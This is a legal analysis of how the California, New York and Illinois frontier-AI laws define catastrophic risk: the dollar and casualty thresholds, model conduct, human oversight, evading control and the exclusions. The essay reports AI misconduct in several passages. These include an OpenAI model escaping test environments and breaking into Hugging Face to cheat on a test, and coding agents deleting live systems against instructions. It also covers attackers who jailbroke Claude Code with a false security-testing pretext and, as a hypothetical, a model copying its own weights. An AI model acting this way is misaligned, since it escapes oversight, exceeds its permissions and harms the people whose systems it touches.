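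The laws don't specify the date for valuing stolen property, which can determine whether a cryptocurrency theft meets the threshold. The bitcoin that a hacker stole from the exchange Bitfinex in August 2016 was worth about $71 million at the time. By February 2022, when US authorities arrested two people over the theft, the same coins were worth about $4.5 billion. California courts usually start from the value at the time of the taking, which would keep the Bitfinex theft far below the threshold. The laws also don't provide for subtracting recovered property, so on the most natural reading, a $1.5 billion theft remains a $1.5 billion loss even if the police find most of it within a year.

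### Falling prices

The laws exclude lost equity value, so even a very deep stock-market crash does not count. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The companies in the S&P 500 lost about $136 billion of market value within minutes and regained it almost as fast. If a model did the same without human supervision, its conduct would be a cyberattack, but none of the $136 billion would count.

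The exclusion covers only the value of shares. If a model transferred $1.2 billion of stock out of its owners' accounts, the theft would still count, because the owners would have lost property in the ordinary sense. The exclusion doesn't mention bonds, currencies or cryptocurrency, so it is unclear whether a fall in their price counts. Legislators may have excluded equity because falling prices would otherwise be a form of damage, in which case a $1 billion fall in bond prices should count. Or they may have added the exclusion only to remove doubt. The Assembly committee's September analysis supports both readings. It lists the exclusion among exemptions added to meet opponents' concerns, but later describes the amendment as one that "clarifies" the bill.

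The second argument is better for ordinary market movements. An investor whose bond falls from $100 to $90 still owns the same promise of repayment, and nothing has damaged it. A bond that becomes worthless because an attack destroyed the company that issued it is harder to classify.

Goodwill, the value of a company's reputation and customer loyalty, creates a similar problem. California's Business and Professions Code treats it as property. If a model's attack drives away half of a bank's customers, the bank could claim it lost several billion dollars of goodwill. But its share price would fall for the same reason, and the law excludes that fall. Counting the loss as goodwill would leave the exclusion with little effect, so a court would probably be reluctant to allow it.

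### Destroyed and copied data

Destroyed data probably counts as lost property. New York's highest court held in *Thyroff v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance* (2007) that a person can sue for the wrongful taking of electronic records just as for paper ones. Putting a dollar value on the loss is harder. If a company has a backup, the damage is roughly the cost of restoring the files. Without a backup, it could be the cost of recreating them or their value to the business.

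Published estimates of cyber losses rarely separate these sums from lost business. Russian military hackers released the NotPetya malware in Ukraine in 2017. It spread around the world, and the White House later put the damage at $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk put its loss at up to $300 million, much of it revenue missed while its systems were down. Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, but even replacing every personal computer at $1,500 each would have cost less than $70 million. Someone applying the statutory figure to a similar attack would have to separate the ruined machines and data from the missed revenue, company by company.

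Copied data may also count, even though the owner still has it. The US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property and that disclosing it to others destroys the owner's interest. None of the definitions requires the property to belong to someone other than the developer. A model that copied its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to a public server would have evaded its developer's control. If the weights were worth more than $1 billion as a secret, the developer's own loss might make this a catastrophic risk under the laws, even if the copy never harmed anyone else.

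### Lost sales and pure economic loss

Many large accidents cost businesses far more in lost trade than in broken equipment. Lawyers call a financial loss "pure economic loss" when it does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. California's leading modern case is *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). For about four months from October 2015, a well at the Aliso Canyon storage site near Los Angeles leaked natural gas, and thousands of residents moved out of the area. Local businesses lost customers and sued the gas company for their lost income alone, without claiming that the gas had damaged their premises or hurt anyone.

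The California Supreme Court accepted that their losses were real but held that the gas company had no duty in negligence to protect them from purely economic harm. The court worried mainly about where liability would stop. If a restaurant near the leak could recover its lost earnings, then its suppliers, its laid-off waiters and the shops where those waiters spent their wages would have similar claims. The court kept an exception for special relationships. In *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), for example, it had let a restaurant sue a contractor whose late work on the building disrupted the restaurant's business.

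The AI laws don't make anyone pay for a catastrophe, so unlimited liability is much less of a concern, and a legislature could have counted lost sales without exposing developers to lawsuits. But the wording makes the same distinction as the court. The $1 billion must be "damage to, or loss of, property", and an undamaged shop with no customers has lost expected income rather than property. If a model's attack closed every restaurant in Los Angeles for a month without damaging anything, the lost sales would probably add nothing to the total.

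It is less clear whether lost sales that follow from physical damage count. The owner of a factory that burns down can normally recover both the building's value and the lost profits from whoever carelessly started the fire. But the AI laws refer to "damage", the harm itself, rather than "damages", the compensation a court awards. On that wording, only the value of the factory counts. A developer whose estimate is near $1 billion would be wise to calculate the total with and without lost profits.

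### Clean-up costs

The cost of cleaning contaminated property probably counts, because it measures how badly the contamination damaged the property. In *AIU Insurance v. Superior Court* (1990), the California Supreme Court treated pollution as property damage under an insurance policy and the cost of removing it as covered. The court distinguished this cost from the cost of measures a company takes before any pollution occurs. By the same logic, the cost of decontaminating a station after an attack would count, but the cost of installing detectors in all other stations would not.

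The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people and made 17 others ill, far short of 50 casualties. Researchers later put the cost of decontaminating the affected buildings at about $320 million, while an FBI document put the total damage at more than $1 billion. A similar attack carried out with a model's help would be a catastrophic risk if all the damage in the FBI's figure counted as property damage, but not if only the decontamination did. This assumes that the two batches of letters would count as a single incident.

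### What "rights in money or property" may have covered

Earlier drafts of SB 53 and New York's 2025 RAISE text counted damage to "rights in money or property" instead of "property". So did an Illinois AI bill that would have covered risks to more than 100 people. Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, referred only to "rights in property".

Dropping the word "money" probably changed little, since money is property anyway, but dropping "rights" may have changed more. A person's right to use something can be violated while the thing stays intact. Suppose a model freezes $5 billion of bank deposits for three days and then releases them, or locks the tenants of an office tower out for a month. Both acts interfere with rights in money or property, but the current wording probably doesn't cover them, because the deposits and the tower are undamaged and their owners get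 them back.

The older phrase might also have covered some lost income, such as payment a company has a right to under a signed contract, but a shop has no such right to future customers' spending. The California Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003). A broker lost an expected commission of more than $30 million when a competitor won a military contract, allegedly through bribery. The court held that the broker could not recover the commission as restitution under the state's unfair competition law, because it had only expected the money and never owned it. Lost sales on a shopping street would therefore have been hard to include under either version of SB 53.

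But the change also added "loss of" property, which plainly covers theft, even if the stolen object is undamaged.

### No adjustment for inflation

None of the laws adjusts the $1 billion for inflation. If prices rise by 2.5 percent a year, $1 billion will be worth about $780 million in today's money after ten years and about $610 million after twenty. The property threshold will therefore fall in real terms while the casualty threshold stays the same. California's SB 1047 did include an inflation adjustment, but it applied to the training costs that determined which models the bill covered, not to its $500 million damage threshold.

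Inflation slowly widens the law's reach by lowering the real value of the dollar threshold, which a legislature might welcome. But no official has a specific duty to check whether the figure still makes sense. California's yearly review does not cover it, and the first reports from the supervising offices in New York and Illinois, which may recommend changes, are not due until January 2028 and January 2029, respectively.

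### Where the numbers came from

The legislative record gives no reason for choosing either 50 people or $1 billion. The Assembly committee's July remark about "the most dire situations" explains why the figures are large, but not why legislators chose these particular ones. The floor analysis of the 2 September version includes the new casualty figure of 50 but does not mention the drop from 100.

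The lower casualty figure widened the definition, so concessions to industry don't explain it. The September analysis lists more than a dozen changes that narrowed the bill to satisfy opponents, and the lower figure is not among them. None of the letters excerpted in that analysis disputes either number. In the floor analysis, the Chamber of Progress complains that the definition "lacks clear and objective thresholds", although it then contained two. Supporters may have won the lower number in return for some of the narrowing changes, but no document records this.

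The earlier pair of figures, 100 people and $1 billion, appeared in bills in California, New York and Illinois, and also in the 2025 risk management framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In it, xAI promised extra safeguards against requests that posed a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The Illinois bill with these figures also refers to a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk". The shared wording suggests that the drafters borrowed from one another or from a common source, but it doesn't show who first chose the numbers or why.

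New York and Illinois took their numbers from California, so the agreement among the three states is weak evidence that the numbers are right.

### Thresholds in other fields and in company policies

Other institutions define the worst kind of harm with very different numbers:

| Definition | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| US military safety standard, "catastrophic" | One death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
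| Extraordinary nuclear occurrence | Five or more people off the site killed or hospitalized within 30 days | $5 million or more off the site, or $2.5 million for one person |
| The three state AI laws | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property |
| xAI, 2025 | More than 100 killed | More than $1 billion |
| Federal infrastructure list, lower tier | More than 2,500 prompt deaths | More than $25 billion in the first year |
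| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

The military standard, MIL-STD-882E, helps engineers rank the hazards of a weapon or vehicle while they design it. A single death is enough for the top category. So is irreversible and significant damage to the environment, which the AI laws count only if it is also damage to property. The threshold can be this low because engineers decide how to handle a hazard by combining its category with an estimate of how likely the accident is.

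The nuclear rule, in part 140 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, is closer in structure to the AI laws. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, the companies involved lose some of their usual legal defences against victims' claims. Before making that declaration, the Commission must find a substantial release of radioactive material or substantial radiation outside the site, and also substantial harm to people or property there. In 1980 the Commission decided that the Three Mile Island accident, the worst at an American commercial reactor, did not qualify.

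The nuclear rule defines several things that the AI laws leave undefined. It counts only people who show objective clinical evidence of physical injury, which excludes purely psychiatric harm, and its 30-day limit excludes later cancers. Its definition of damage includes the cost of putting property back into use, the loss of its use, and money spent on protective measures such as an evacuation. Widespread smaller losses also qualify if 50 or more people each lose at least $5,000 and the total is at least $1 million. The AI laws could have included this kind of detail without changing either number. The rule also shows how inflation can erode a fixed dollar threshold, because its figures date from 1968 and consumer prices have since risen about ninefold.

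The Department of Homeland Security has used much higher figures to identify the most important infrastructure. Under criteria from around 2010, a site qualified for the lower of two tiers if its loss threatened at least two of four outcomes: more than 2,500 prompt deaths, more than $25 billion of economic loss in the first year, an evacuation of more than a month, or a severe weakening of national security. For the upper tier, the thresholds for deaths and economic loss rose to 5,000 and $75 billion. The department used these figures to ration attention and protection among thousands of sites, so it had to set them high enough to exclude most sites. A duty to assess and disclose a danger doesn't ration anything in that way, so a much lower figure is easier to defend.

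AI companies' own definitions mostly set high thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which describes how the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, OpenAI's thresholds are about 40 times the statutory threshold for people and 200 times the one for money. OpenAI's measure is broader in one respect, because "economic damage" can include lost sales and falling share prices, which the state laws leave out.

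A company can't substitute its own definition for the statutory one. Its frontier AI framework must explain how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. Suppose OpenAI judged that a model could help a small group poison 300 people but not help anyone harm thousands. That danger would fall below OpenAI's own definition of severe harm, but the law would still require its framework to address it.

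## The three kinds of model conduct and the causal link

A human's role in an attack matters for some kinds of model conduct and not others. A model's expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counts even if a person plans the whole attack, but a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft counts only if no person meaningfully supervises the model. Evading control counts whether or not the model does anything criminal.

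### Expert-level help with a weapon

The laws cover a model "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of one of the four kinds of weapon. This wording doesn't require knowledge or intent on the model's part. Answers that together amount to expert help therefore count even if the user hid the purpose by splitting the project into harmless-looking questions.

None of the laws defines "expert-level", which could describe the quality of the help or how much the user gains from it. A trained specialist who receives advice no better than what she already knows gets expert-level help in the first sense but gains almost nothing. The first meaning fits the words better, because "expert-level" describes the assistance, not the person receiving it. The specialist's case would probably still fall outside the definition, because the model must also contribute materially to the harm.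 A developer therefore has to test both the quality of a model's answers and how much they improve a user's chance of success.

The laws don't define "weapon" either. The federal chemical weapons statute defines the term mainly by purpose, so an ordinary toxic chemical can be a weapon if someone intends to hurt people with it. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court refused to apply that statute to a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's door and car, partly because nobody would ordinarily call them chemical weapons. The AI laws' threshold of more than 50 casualties excludes cases this small. A definition by purpose also excludes accidents. If a model gives expert advice to a vaccine laboratory and a dangerous virus escapes, no one has created or released a weapon, however many people die.

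The first kind of conduct does not cover guns, missiles or ordinary explosives. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists conventional weapons development as one of seven areas in which the company had recently disrupted misuse of its models. The state laws allow a developer to leave that area out of its catastrophic risk assessment unless the model also acts alone or evades control.

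### What counts as human oversight

The second kind of conduct must take place with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Any one of the three, if meaningful, takes the conduct outside the definition. The wording is not limited to the developer's staff, so supervision by an attacker would also count.

Davis Wright Tremaine shortens the phrase to "unsupervised", dropping the word "meaningful", which matters when a person is present but does nothing useful. An employee who approves a thousand of a model's actions an hour without reading them doesn't provide meaningful oversight. The case is less clear for someone who watches every action but can't stop the model, although oversight that can't change anything is hard to call meaningful. Monitoring by a second AI system doesn't count, because it isn't human.

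The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the clearest real example of a model acting alone. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI said its AI had found ways onto the internet "without human direction" and had used stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers. It was seeking information to cheat on a test. The social scientist Hannes Cools objected that this account shifts blame from the company to the technology, because OpenAI's staff had decided to switch off some of the safeguards.

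Cools has a good point about responsibility, but it doesn't put the attack outside the definition. People build, configure and start every model. If those earlier decisions counted as oversight, no model could act without it, and this part of the law would never apply. The decision to weaken the safeguards is better evidence that oversight was missing than that it was present.

The conduct must also be either a cyberattack or something that would be one of the four crimes if a human did it. The laws don't define "cyberattack" or require it to be a crime. A glossary from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, defines a cyberattack partly by its purpose, such as disrupting a computer system or stealing controlled information. By that definition, a model commits a cyberattack if it breaks into a hospital's network to steal records, but not if it crashes the network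 with a faulty update.

### Attacks that people direct

The oversight condition excludes human-directed attacks from the second kind of conduct, no matter how many people they kill.

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is a borderline case. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. People chose the targets and built a system around the model. They split the work into innocent-seeming tasks and told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. The model then searched the victims' systems, wrote code to exploit weaknesses, and collected and sorted private data.

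Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people intervened at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each hacking campaign. At peak activity, the model made thousands of requests, often several per second. The operators could have reviewed only a small fraction of them.

This campaign as a whole probably had meaningful human oversight, because people chose whom to attack and reviewed the model's findings before it went further. Anthropic describes the attack as "executed without substantial human intervention", which sounds close to the statutory phrase, but human intervention can be meaningful even when it is rare.

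A court could instead consider each part of the campaign separately. Suppose that between two reviews the model deleted a hospital's records without being asked to, and patients died as a result. The operators would have supervised the campaign but not the deletion. Since the statute refers to "conduct" and not to an operation or a plan, it seems right to examine the act that caused the harm. On this view, some of the model's conduct could still meet the definition even if a human directed the attack.

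An attack is harder still to classify when the attacker gives one order and leaves. If a terrorist tells a model to cause as many deaths as possible and then stops watching, a human has directed the attack. But an order given beforehand is not supervision in the usual sense, and it is hardly an intervention in what follows, so the definition probably covers this attack. It would then exclude an attack in which the terrorist checked the model's work, even if both attacks killed the same number of people.

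By September 2026, every kind of attacker Anthropic had investigated, including lone individuals, was using the methods of the 2025 campaign. In its September report, Anthropic wrote that people "remained in the loop" by setting targets and reviewing stolen data. One criminal group used AI agents for nearly all the work of a breach that reached about 200 organisations through a shared software supplier. In a larger breach that reached thousands of organisations, a person used the model to understand the supplier's systems and build tools. The larger attack was therefore less autonomous and less likely to involve the kinds of model conduct named in the laws. Anthropic reported no casualties or billion-dollar losses from either breach.

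The gap may matter less in a developer's testing than in the definition. A model that can do 90 percent of an attack under supervision may soon do all of it alone, so a developer that assesses unsupervised attacks has to study many of the same abilities. The safeguards could still differ, because a developer worried about people misusing its model would screen customers and monitor accounts, while one worried only about a model acting alone would focus on containing the model.

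### Crimes without a criminal mind

Murder, assault, extortion and theft depend partly on what the offender knows or wants. The statutes treat the model's "conduct" as if a human had committed it, but they don't specify what that human would have known or wanted.

The comparison with a human should account for mental state. Otherwise, every killing by an unsupervised model could be murder, including a pure accident, even though the same killing by a human might be manslaughter or no crime at all. It is more sensible to compare the model with a person who had the same information and acted for the same apparent reasons. Evidence of those reasons could include the model's instructions, the record of its actions and any reasoning it wrote down before acting.

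The list includes murder but not manslaughter, though murder covers some deaths that the killer didn't intend. In California it includes killing by someone who knows that an act endangers life and consciously disregards the danger. New York has a similar rule for recklessness that shows "depraved indifference to human life", and Illinois counts a killing as murder if the offender knew that the act created a strong probability of death or great bodily harm. A model that continued with a plan after calculating that the plan would probably kill people could meet all three definitions.

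### Three meanings of "assault"

The differences are much greater for assault. California's definition dates from 1872, and FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code* still defines assault as an unlawful attempt, with a present ability, to injure someone violently. The California Supreme Court's *People v. Williams* (2001) explains the mental state this requires. The defendant had fired what he called a warning shot from a shotgun at a rival's truck while the rival crouched about a foot and a half from the fender. The shot hit nobody.

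The court held that assault requires an intentional act and actual knowledge of the facts that make the act likely to result directly in force against another person. The offender need not want to injure anyone, or even be aware of the risk. But "mere recklessness or criminal negligence is still not enough", and a conviction can't be based on facts that the offender should have known but didn't.

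"Present ability" also limits timing, though not strictly. In *People v. Chance* (2008), the California Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for assaulting an officer even though his gun was pointed away from the officer and its firing chamber was empty, because he could have shot the officer almost immediately. The rule would be harder to apply to a model that ships contaminated medicine to patients who will take it weeks later.

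New York's offence requires an actual injury but can be committed with a less guilty state of mind. Under the New York State Senate's *Assault in the third degree* (2014), a person commits assault by injuring someone intentionally or recklessly. Criminal negligence is enough if the injury is caused with a deadly weapon or a "dangerous instrument", which in New York can include a vehicle.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Assault* provision gives "assault" a third meaning, which is knowingly making someone reasonably expect a battery. Causing bodily harm is a separate crime, which the *Battery* provision defines and the state's AI law does not list. Illinois Legal Aid Online describes the difference as fear of harm versus physical contact.

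| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the act injure someone? | No | Yes | No |
| Is recklessness enough? | No | Yes | No |
| Must the victim expect the harm? | No | No | Yes |

Suppose an unsupervised model runs a fleet of driverless trucks. Its data show that some brakes may fail, but it keeps the trucks moving to meet a schedule, and one crashes into a crowd and seriously injures 60 people. A person who consciously took that risk would probably have committed assault in New York. It would not be assault in California, because the person would not have known facts that made a collision probable on that trip. It would not be assault in Illinois either, because the person did not knowingly threaten anyone.

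Suppose the model deliberately drives a truck into a building and seriously injures 60 people in their sleep. This would be assault in New York and California. In Illinois it would be battery but, on a literal reading, not assault, because the sleeping victims never expected it.

None of the three AI laws specifies whose criminal law applies. California's law lists the crimes without referring to the state's Penal Code, New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* doesn't refer to the state's Penal Law, and the Illinois law doesn't refer to the Illinois Criminal Code. The harm may also occur in another state or country. A court would most naturally start with its own state's definition, since legislators usually use the name of a crime in the sense it has in their own code.

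The other names on the list weaken that presumption outside California. "Theft by false pretense" is a familiar term in California law, but New York calls theft "larceny" and treats extortion as one form of it, and Illinois prosecutes much of what other states call extortion as "intimidation". New York and Illinois evidently copied the list without adapting it to their own codes, so their courts may have to give the words a general meaning. The US Supreme Court did this in *Taylor v. United States* (1990), adopting a single definition of burglary for a federal sentencing law because the states' definitions differed.

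A general meaning of "assault" that includes battery would be especially useful in Illinois, and a court there would have good reason to adopt it. It would be odd to count serious injuries toward the threshold but exclude a deliberate attack because the victims were asleep. New York's supervising office could settle the point without a court, because it may adopt rules to implement the law. Until the meaning is settled, a developer that writes one framework for all three states would be safest planning for the widest meaning, including the recklessly caused injuries that count under New York law.

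### Evading control

The third kind of conduct is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". It has no human-oversight condition and does not have to be a crime. Fortune (2026) reports that the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face attack had also escaped from isolated test environments on other occasions, without breaking into another company's systems. In those escapes the model evaded control, even if it did not carry out a cyberattack. The Hugging Face incident involved both a cyberattack and evasion of control, but it did not cause enough harm to meet the threshold.

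A narrow reading requires the model to resist or escape, for example by disabling a monitor or copying itself to another server. A broad reading also covers any malfunction that its operators can't stop, such as when a software fault disconnects the off switch and the model keeps sending dangerous commands.

The wording favours the narrow reading. Evading something normally means slipping past it, and the model has to do the evading. The California Legislature used different expressions elsewhere in SB 53. One kind of critical safety incident is a "loss of control" that causes death or bodily injury, and another involves deceptive techniques to "subvert the controls" of the developer. The framework must address models "circumventing oversight mechanisms". A court could infer that if legislators had wanted the definition of catastrophic risk to include every loss of control, they would have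 written "loss of control" there too.

California's findings, the opening statements in which the legislature explains its concerns, favour the broad reading. They refer to catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. These examples roughly match the three kinds of named conduct, with loss of control in place of evading control. If the legislature meant the same thing by both terms, the narrow reading leaves out part of what it wanted to address.

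But the finding shows only that some malfunctions evade human control. OpenAI did not want its model to leave the test environment, so the escape was both a malfunction and an evasion. Other malfunctions leave people in control. If a model gives a doctor the wrong dose, the doctor can still ignore the answer or switch the model off.

SB 53 also directs courts to interpret it "liberally" to achieve its purposes, which include alerting the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems. This instruction helps most in doubtful cases. It also weakens any argument by developers that courts should read a law with penalties narrowly, but it doesn't allow a court to replace "evading" with a different word.

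The best reading lies between these two, and says that a model evades control if it gets past a limit set by its developer or user, or keeps acting despite an attempt to stop it, whatever its reason. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes an agent that pursued its goal "far beyond what researchers intended". The agent was apparently trying to get a better test result, not to break free, but it meets this definition because it got past the barrier around it. The case of the disconnected off switch remains doubtful, because the fault kept the operators from stopping the model and the model did nothing new.

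A California court is the most likely to include that case. New York's equivalent finding mentions catastrophic risks but leaves out California's reference to malicious uses and malfunctions, and its law has no liberal-construction clause. The Illinois Act has neither findings nor such a clause, although another bill before the Illinois General Assembly contained findings similar to California's. A general Illinois statute directs courts to read the state's laws liberally, which narrows the difference from California. How the readings apply to accidents in hospitals and power grids depends on the details of each failure.

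The phrase "developer or user" also creates a problem when the two want different things. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers tricked Claude into ignoring Anthropic's rules. The argument that Claude thereby evaded Anthropic's control is weak, because the attackers evaded the rules and Claude followed their instructions. Accepting it would also bring many attacks under the third kind of conduct that the oversight condition excludes from the second, leaving that condition with little effect whenever someone tricked a model in this way.

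### Foreseeable and material

The risk must be "foreseeable and material", two words that courts have interpreted in other settings. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a man sued the companies responsible for a telephone booth beside a busy road after a car hit him inside it. The California Supreme Court explained that an event can be foreseeable without being more likely than not, as long as a reasonably thoughtful person would take it into account. The exact sequence of events usually need not be predictable either, so a developer could foresee that a model might break into other companies' systems without knowing which flaw it would use.

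Which harms count as foreseeable changes with experience. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes dangers once considered hypothetical that are now documented concerns, including models that exploit unknown software flaws and gain unauthorised access to outside databases. After July 2026, a developer could hardly argue that a model's escape from a test environment was unforeseeable. An unforeseeable disaster would still fall outside the definition, even if it killed thousands and involved conduct the definition names.

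"Material" could refer to likelihood alone or to likelihood and size together. American securities law takes the second approach. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that whether merger talks were material depended on both the probability of a merger and its importance to the company. For a risk with probability *p* and *L* casualties, a simple version is the expected harm:

p × L

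A 1-in-1,000 chance of 20,000 casualties gives an expected 20 casualties, while a 1-in-10 chance of 60 gives 6. A developer that ignored every risk below 1 percent would dismiss the first, although its expected harm is more than three times as large. The combined approach makes more sense for a law about catastrophes, because the worst events are often unlikely. No court has yet decided whether that approach applies here.

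### Material contribution

The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model must "materially contribute" to the harm. The closest familiar rule is California's "substantial factor" test for causation in injury cases. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that a contribution need not be large but must be more than negligible or theoretical.

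For example, a developer might judge that a model contributes materially if it raises a group's chance of success in a weapons project from 20 to 60 percent. If the model raises the chance only from 59 to 60 percent, its contribution is much harder to call material. Developers will have to make rough estimates of these chances from tests in which some people have access to the model and others don't.

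The wording requires a closer link between the developer and the harm than between the model's conduct and the harm. The deaths or damage must arise from an incident "involving" a model that does one of the named things. Suppose a model escapes from a data centre and copies itself to a city's emergency computers. A frightened operator shuts the computers down, and 60 people die without ambulances. The operator's decision is the immediate cause of the deaths, but the deaths still arise from an incident involving an evasion of control.

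### The three exclusions

The first exclusion covers information that a model outputs if it is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from another source. This would usually include a textbook chapter that a model repeats. It probably doesn't include the output of a model that finds scattered facts in two hundred articles, resolves the contradictions and answers questions about what went wrong, because no public source offers the information in that form. The exclusion covers only information, so it doesn't apply when a model itself carries out an attack.

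The other source must be something "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't excuse its model's dangerous advice by showing that a competitor's model gives the same advice. The advice is instead compared with what is available from libraries, websites and search engines. That rule could become difficult to apply as people publish more of what models write. If someone posts a model's dangerous answer on a website, the website is arguably a new public source, but accepting that argument would let a developer excuse its model's advice because another model had already given it.

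SB 1047's exclusion was narrower, covering only information an ordinary person could reasonably find. The current laws omit that limit, so a specialist journal that anyone may buy could count as publicly accessible, even if few people would know where to look or understand what they found.

The second exclusion covers "lawful activity of the federal government". If the armed forces lawfully use a frontier model in an attack that kills 60 people, the developer need not treat that as a catastrophic risk. The exclusion does not cover foreign governments, state agencies or unlawful federal activity. It is less clear whether it applies when a model escapes the military's control during a lawful operation. The operation is federal activity, but the government did not choose the escape, so the risk probably still counts. Separately, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract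 between a developer and a federal body. New York and Illinois did not copy that provision.

The third exclusion covers harm from a model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. It overlaps with the main definition but concerns the model itself rather than the developer's activities. The exclusion applies if criminals use a model only to correct the spelling in a ransom note and ordinary malware does all the damage. The attackers in the 2025 campaign also combined Claude with ordinary hacking tools, but Claude plainly contributed because it carried out most of the campaign, so its developer could not have relied on this exclusion.

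## Accidents in power grids, hospitals and other infrastructure

An accident at a power company or water utility can kill or injure hundreds of people without an attack or a loss of control over a model. Most such accidents involve none of the conduct listed in the current definition of catastrophic risk, so they fall outside it however many people they harm.

### The 2003 blackout and the CrowdStrike outage

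Two real accidents give a sense of scale. Neither involved a frontier model.

On 14 August 2003, alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. According to the final report of the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), the operators did not realise this for more than an hour. Meanwhile, three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and shut down. Other lines then overloaded, and the failure spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people.

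News reports linked about 11 deaths to the August 2003 blackout. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated about 90 extra deaths in New York City by comparing deaths during the blackout with the number expected for those days. Only the second figure exceeds the AI laws' threshold of 50. The laws don't specify whether a statistical estimate is enough, but a developer assessing a future risk has to rely on one because it can't identify the victims in advance.

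The property damage may also have fallen short of the $1 billion statutory threshold. Anderson Economic Group, a consulting firm, estimated the total cost at about $6.4 billion, of which $4.2 billion was income that workers and investors lost. Spoiled and wasted goods, the clearest property loss, came to between $380 million and $940 million. The utilities' own costs of $1 billion to $2 billion may have included some damaged equipment.

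The outage of 19 July 2024 began with a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike to software that runs deep inside Windows. The update made the software try to read a 21st item from a list of 20, which crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million machines. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

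Parametrix, which models cyber losses for insurers, estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. Tully and colleagues (2025) found disruptions at about a third of the 2,232 American hospitals whose networks they examined, though they did not measure harm to patients.

Most of the $5.4 billion was probably lost business, which the property threshold excludes. But a computer that won't start is arguably damaged until someone repairs it. If so, the outage may have met the threshold, because repairing 8.5 million machines would cost more than $1 billion at an average of about $118 each, roughly the cost of an hour or two of a technician's time.

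Even so, neither accident would have met the definition if a frontier model had been at fault. A model that failed to raise FirstEnergy's alarms would have contributed to the blackout by doing nothing, but the definition requires the model to be "doing" one of the listed things. A model that wrote CrowdStrike's update would have made a programming mistake, which is not on the list.

### Outages involving AI in 2025 and 2026

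AI agents have caused some small outages. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives, despite an instruction to change nothing. He later recovered the data. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had deleted and rebuilt part of a system in December 2025, interrupting a cloud-computing service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed employees for giving the agent too much access.

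Much larger outages followed in November 2026, but there is no good evidence that an AI agent caused them. They affected banks, Microsoft's email service and the National Security Agency, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for about five hours, according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). Ryan's *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reported the same day that the FAA had ruled out its new AI system, SMART, as the cause. On 1 December the agency's head blamed a badly installed router and a flaw in a fibre-optic line, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026).

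AI had a more indirect role in some of the other outages. Frontier models now find software flaws so quickly that companies are rushing to fix them before attackers can use them. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on repairing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked badly applied fixes to the outages at the banks and the National Security Agency.

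Other accounts of the outages give AI a smaller role. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase blamed an internal software bug, and Microsoft blamed a months-old bug combined with heavy traffic and reduced server capacity. The engineer Liz Fong-Jones told Walker that the outages were a decades-old kind of cascading failure. Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, received its most US problem reports in a year that week, but the previous 30 days had included only three major outages, fewer than the typical five.

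The definition would probably not cover a larger accident of the same kind as the bank outages, even if AI-driven repairs did cause them. A model that finds a flaw for a bank is doing what the bank asked, and the bank's staff decide how to fix the flaw. The model's work may contribute materially to the outage, but the model has not attacked anyone or evaded control.

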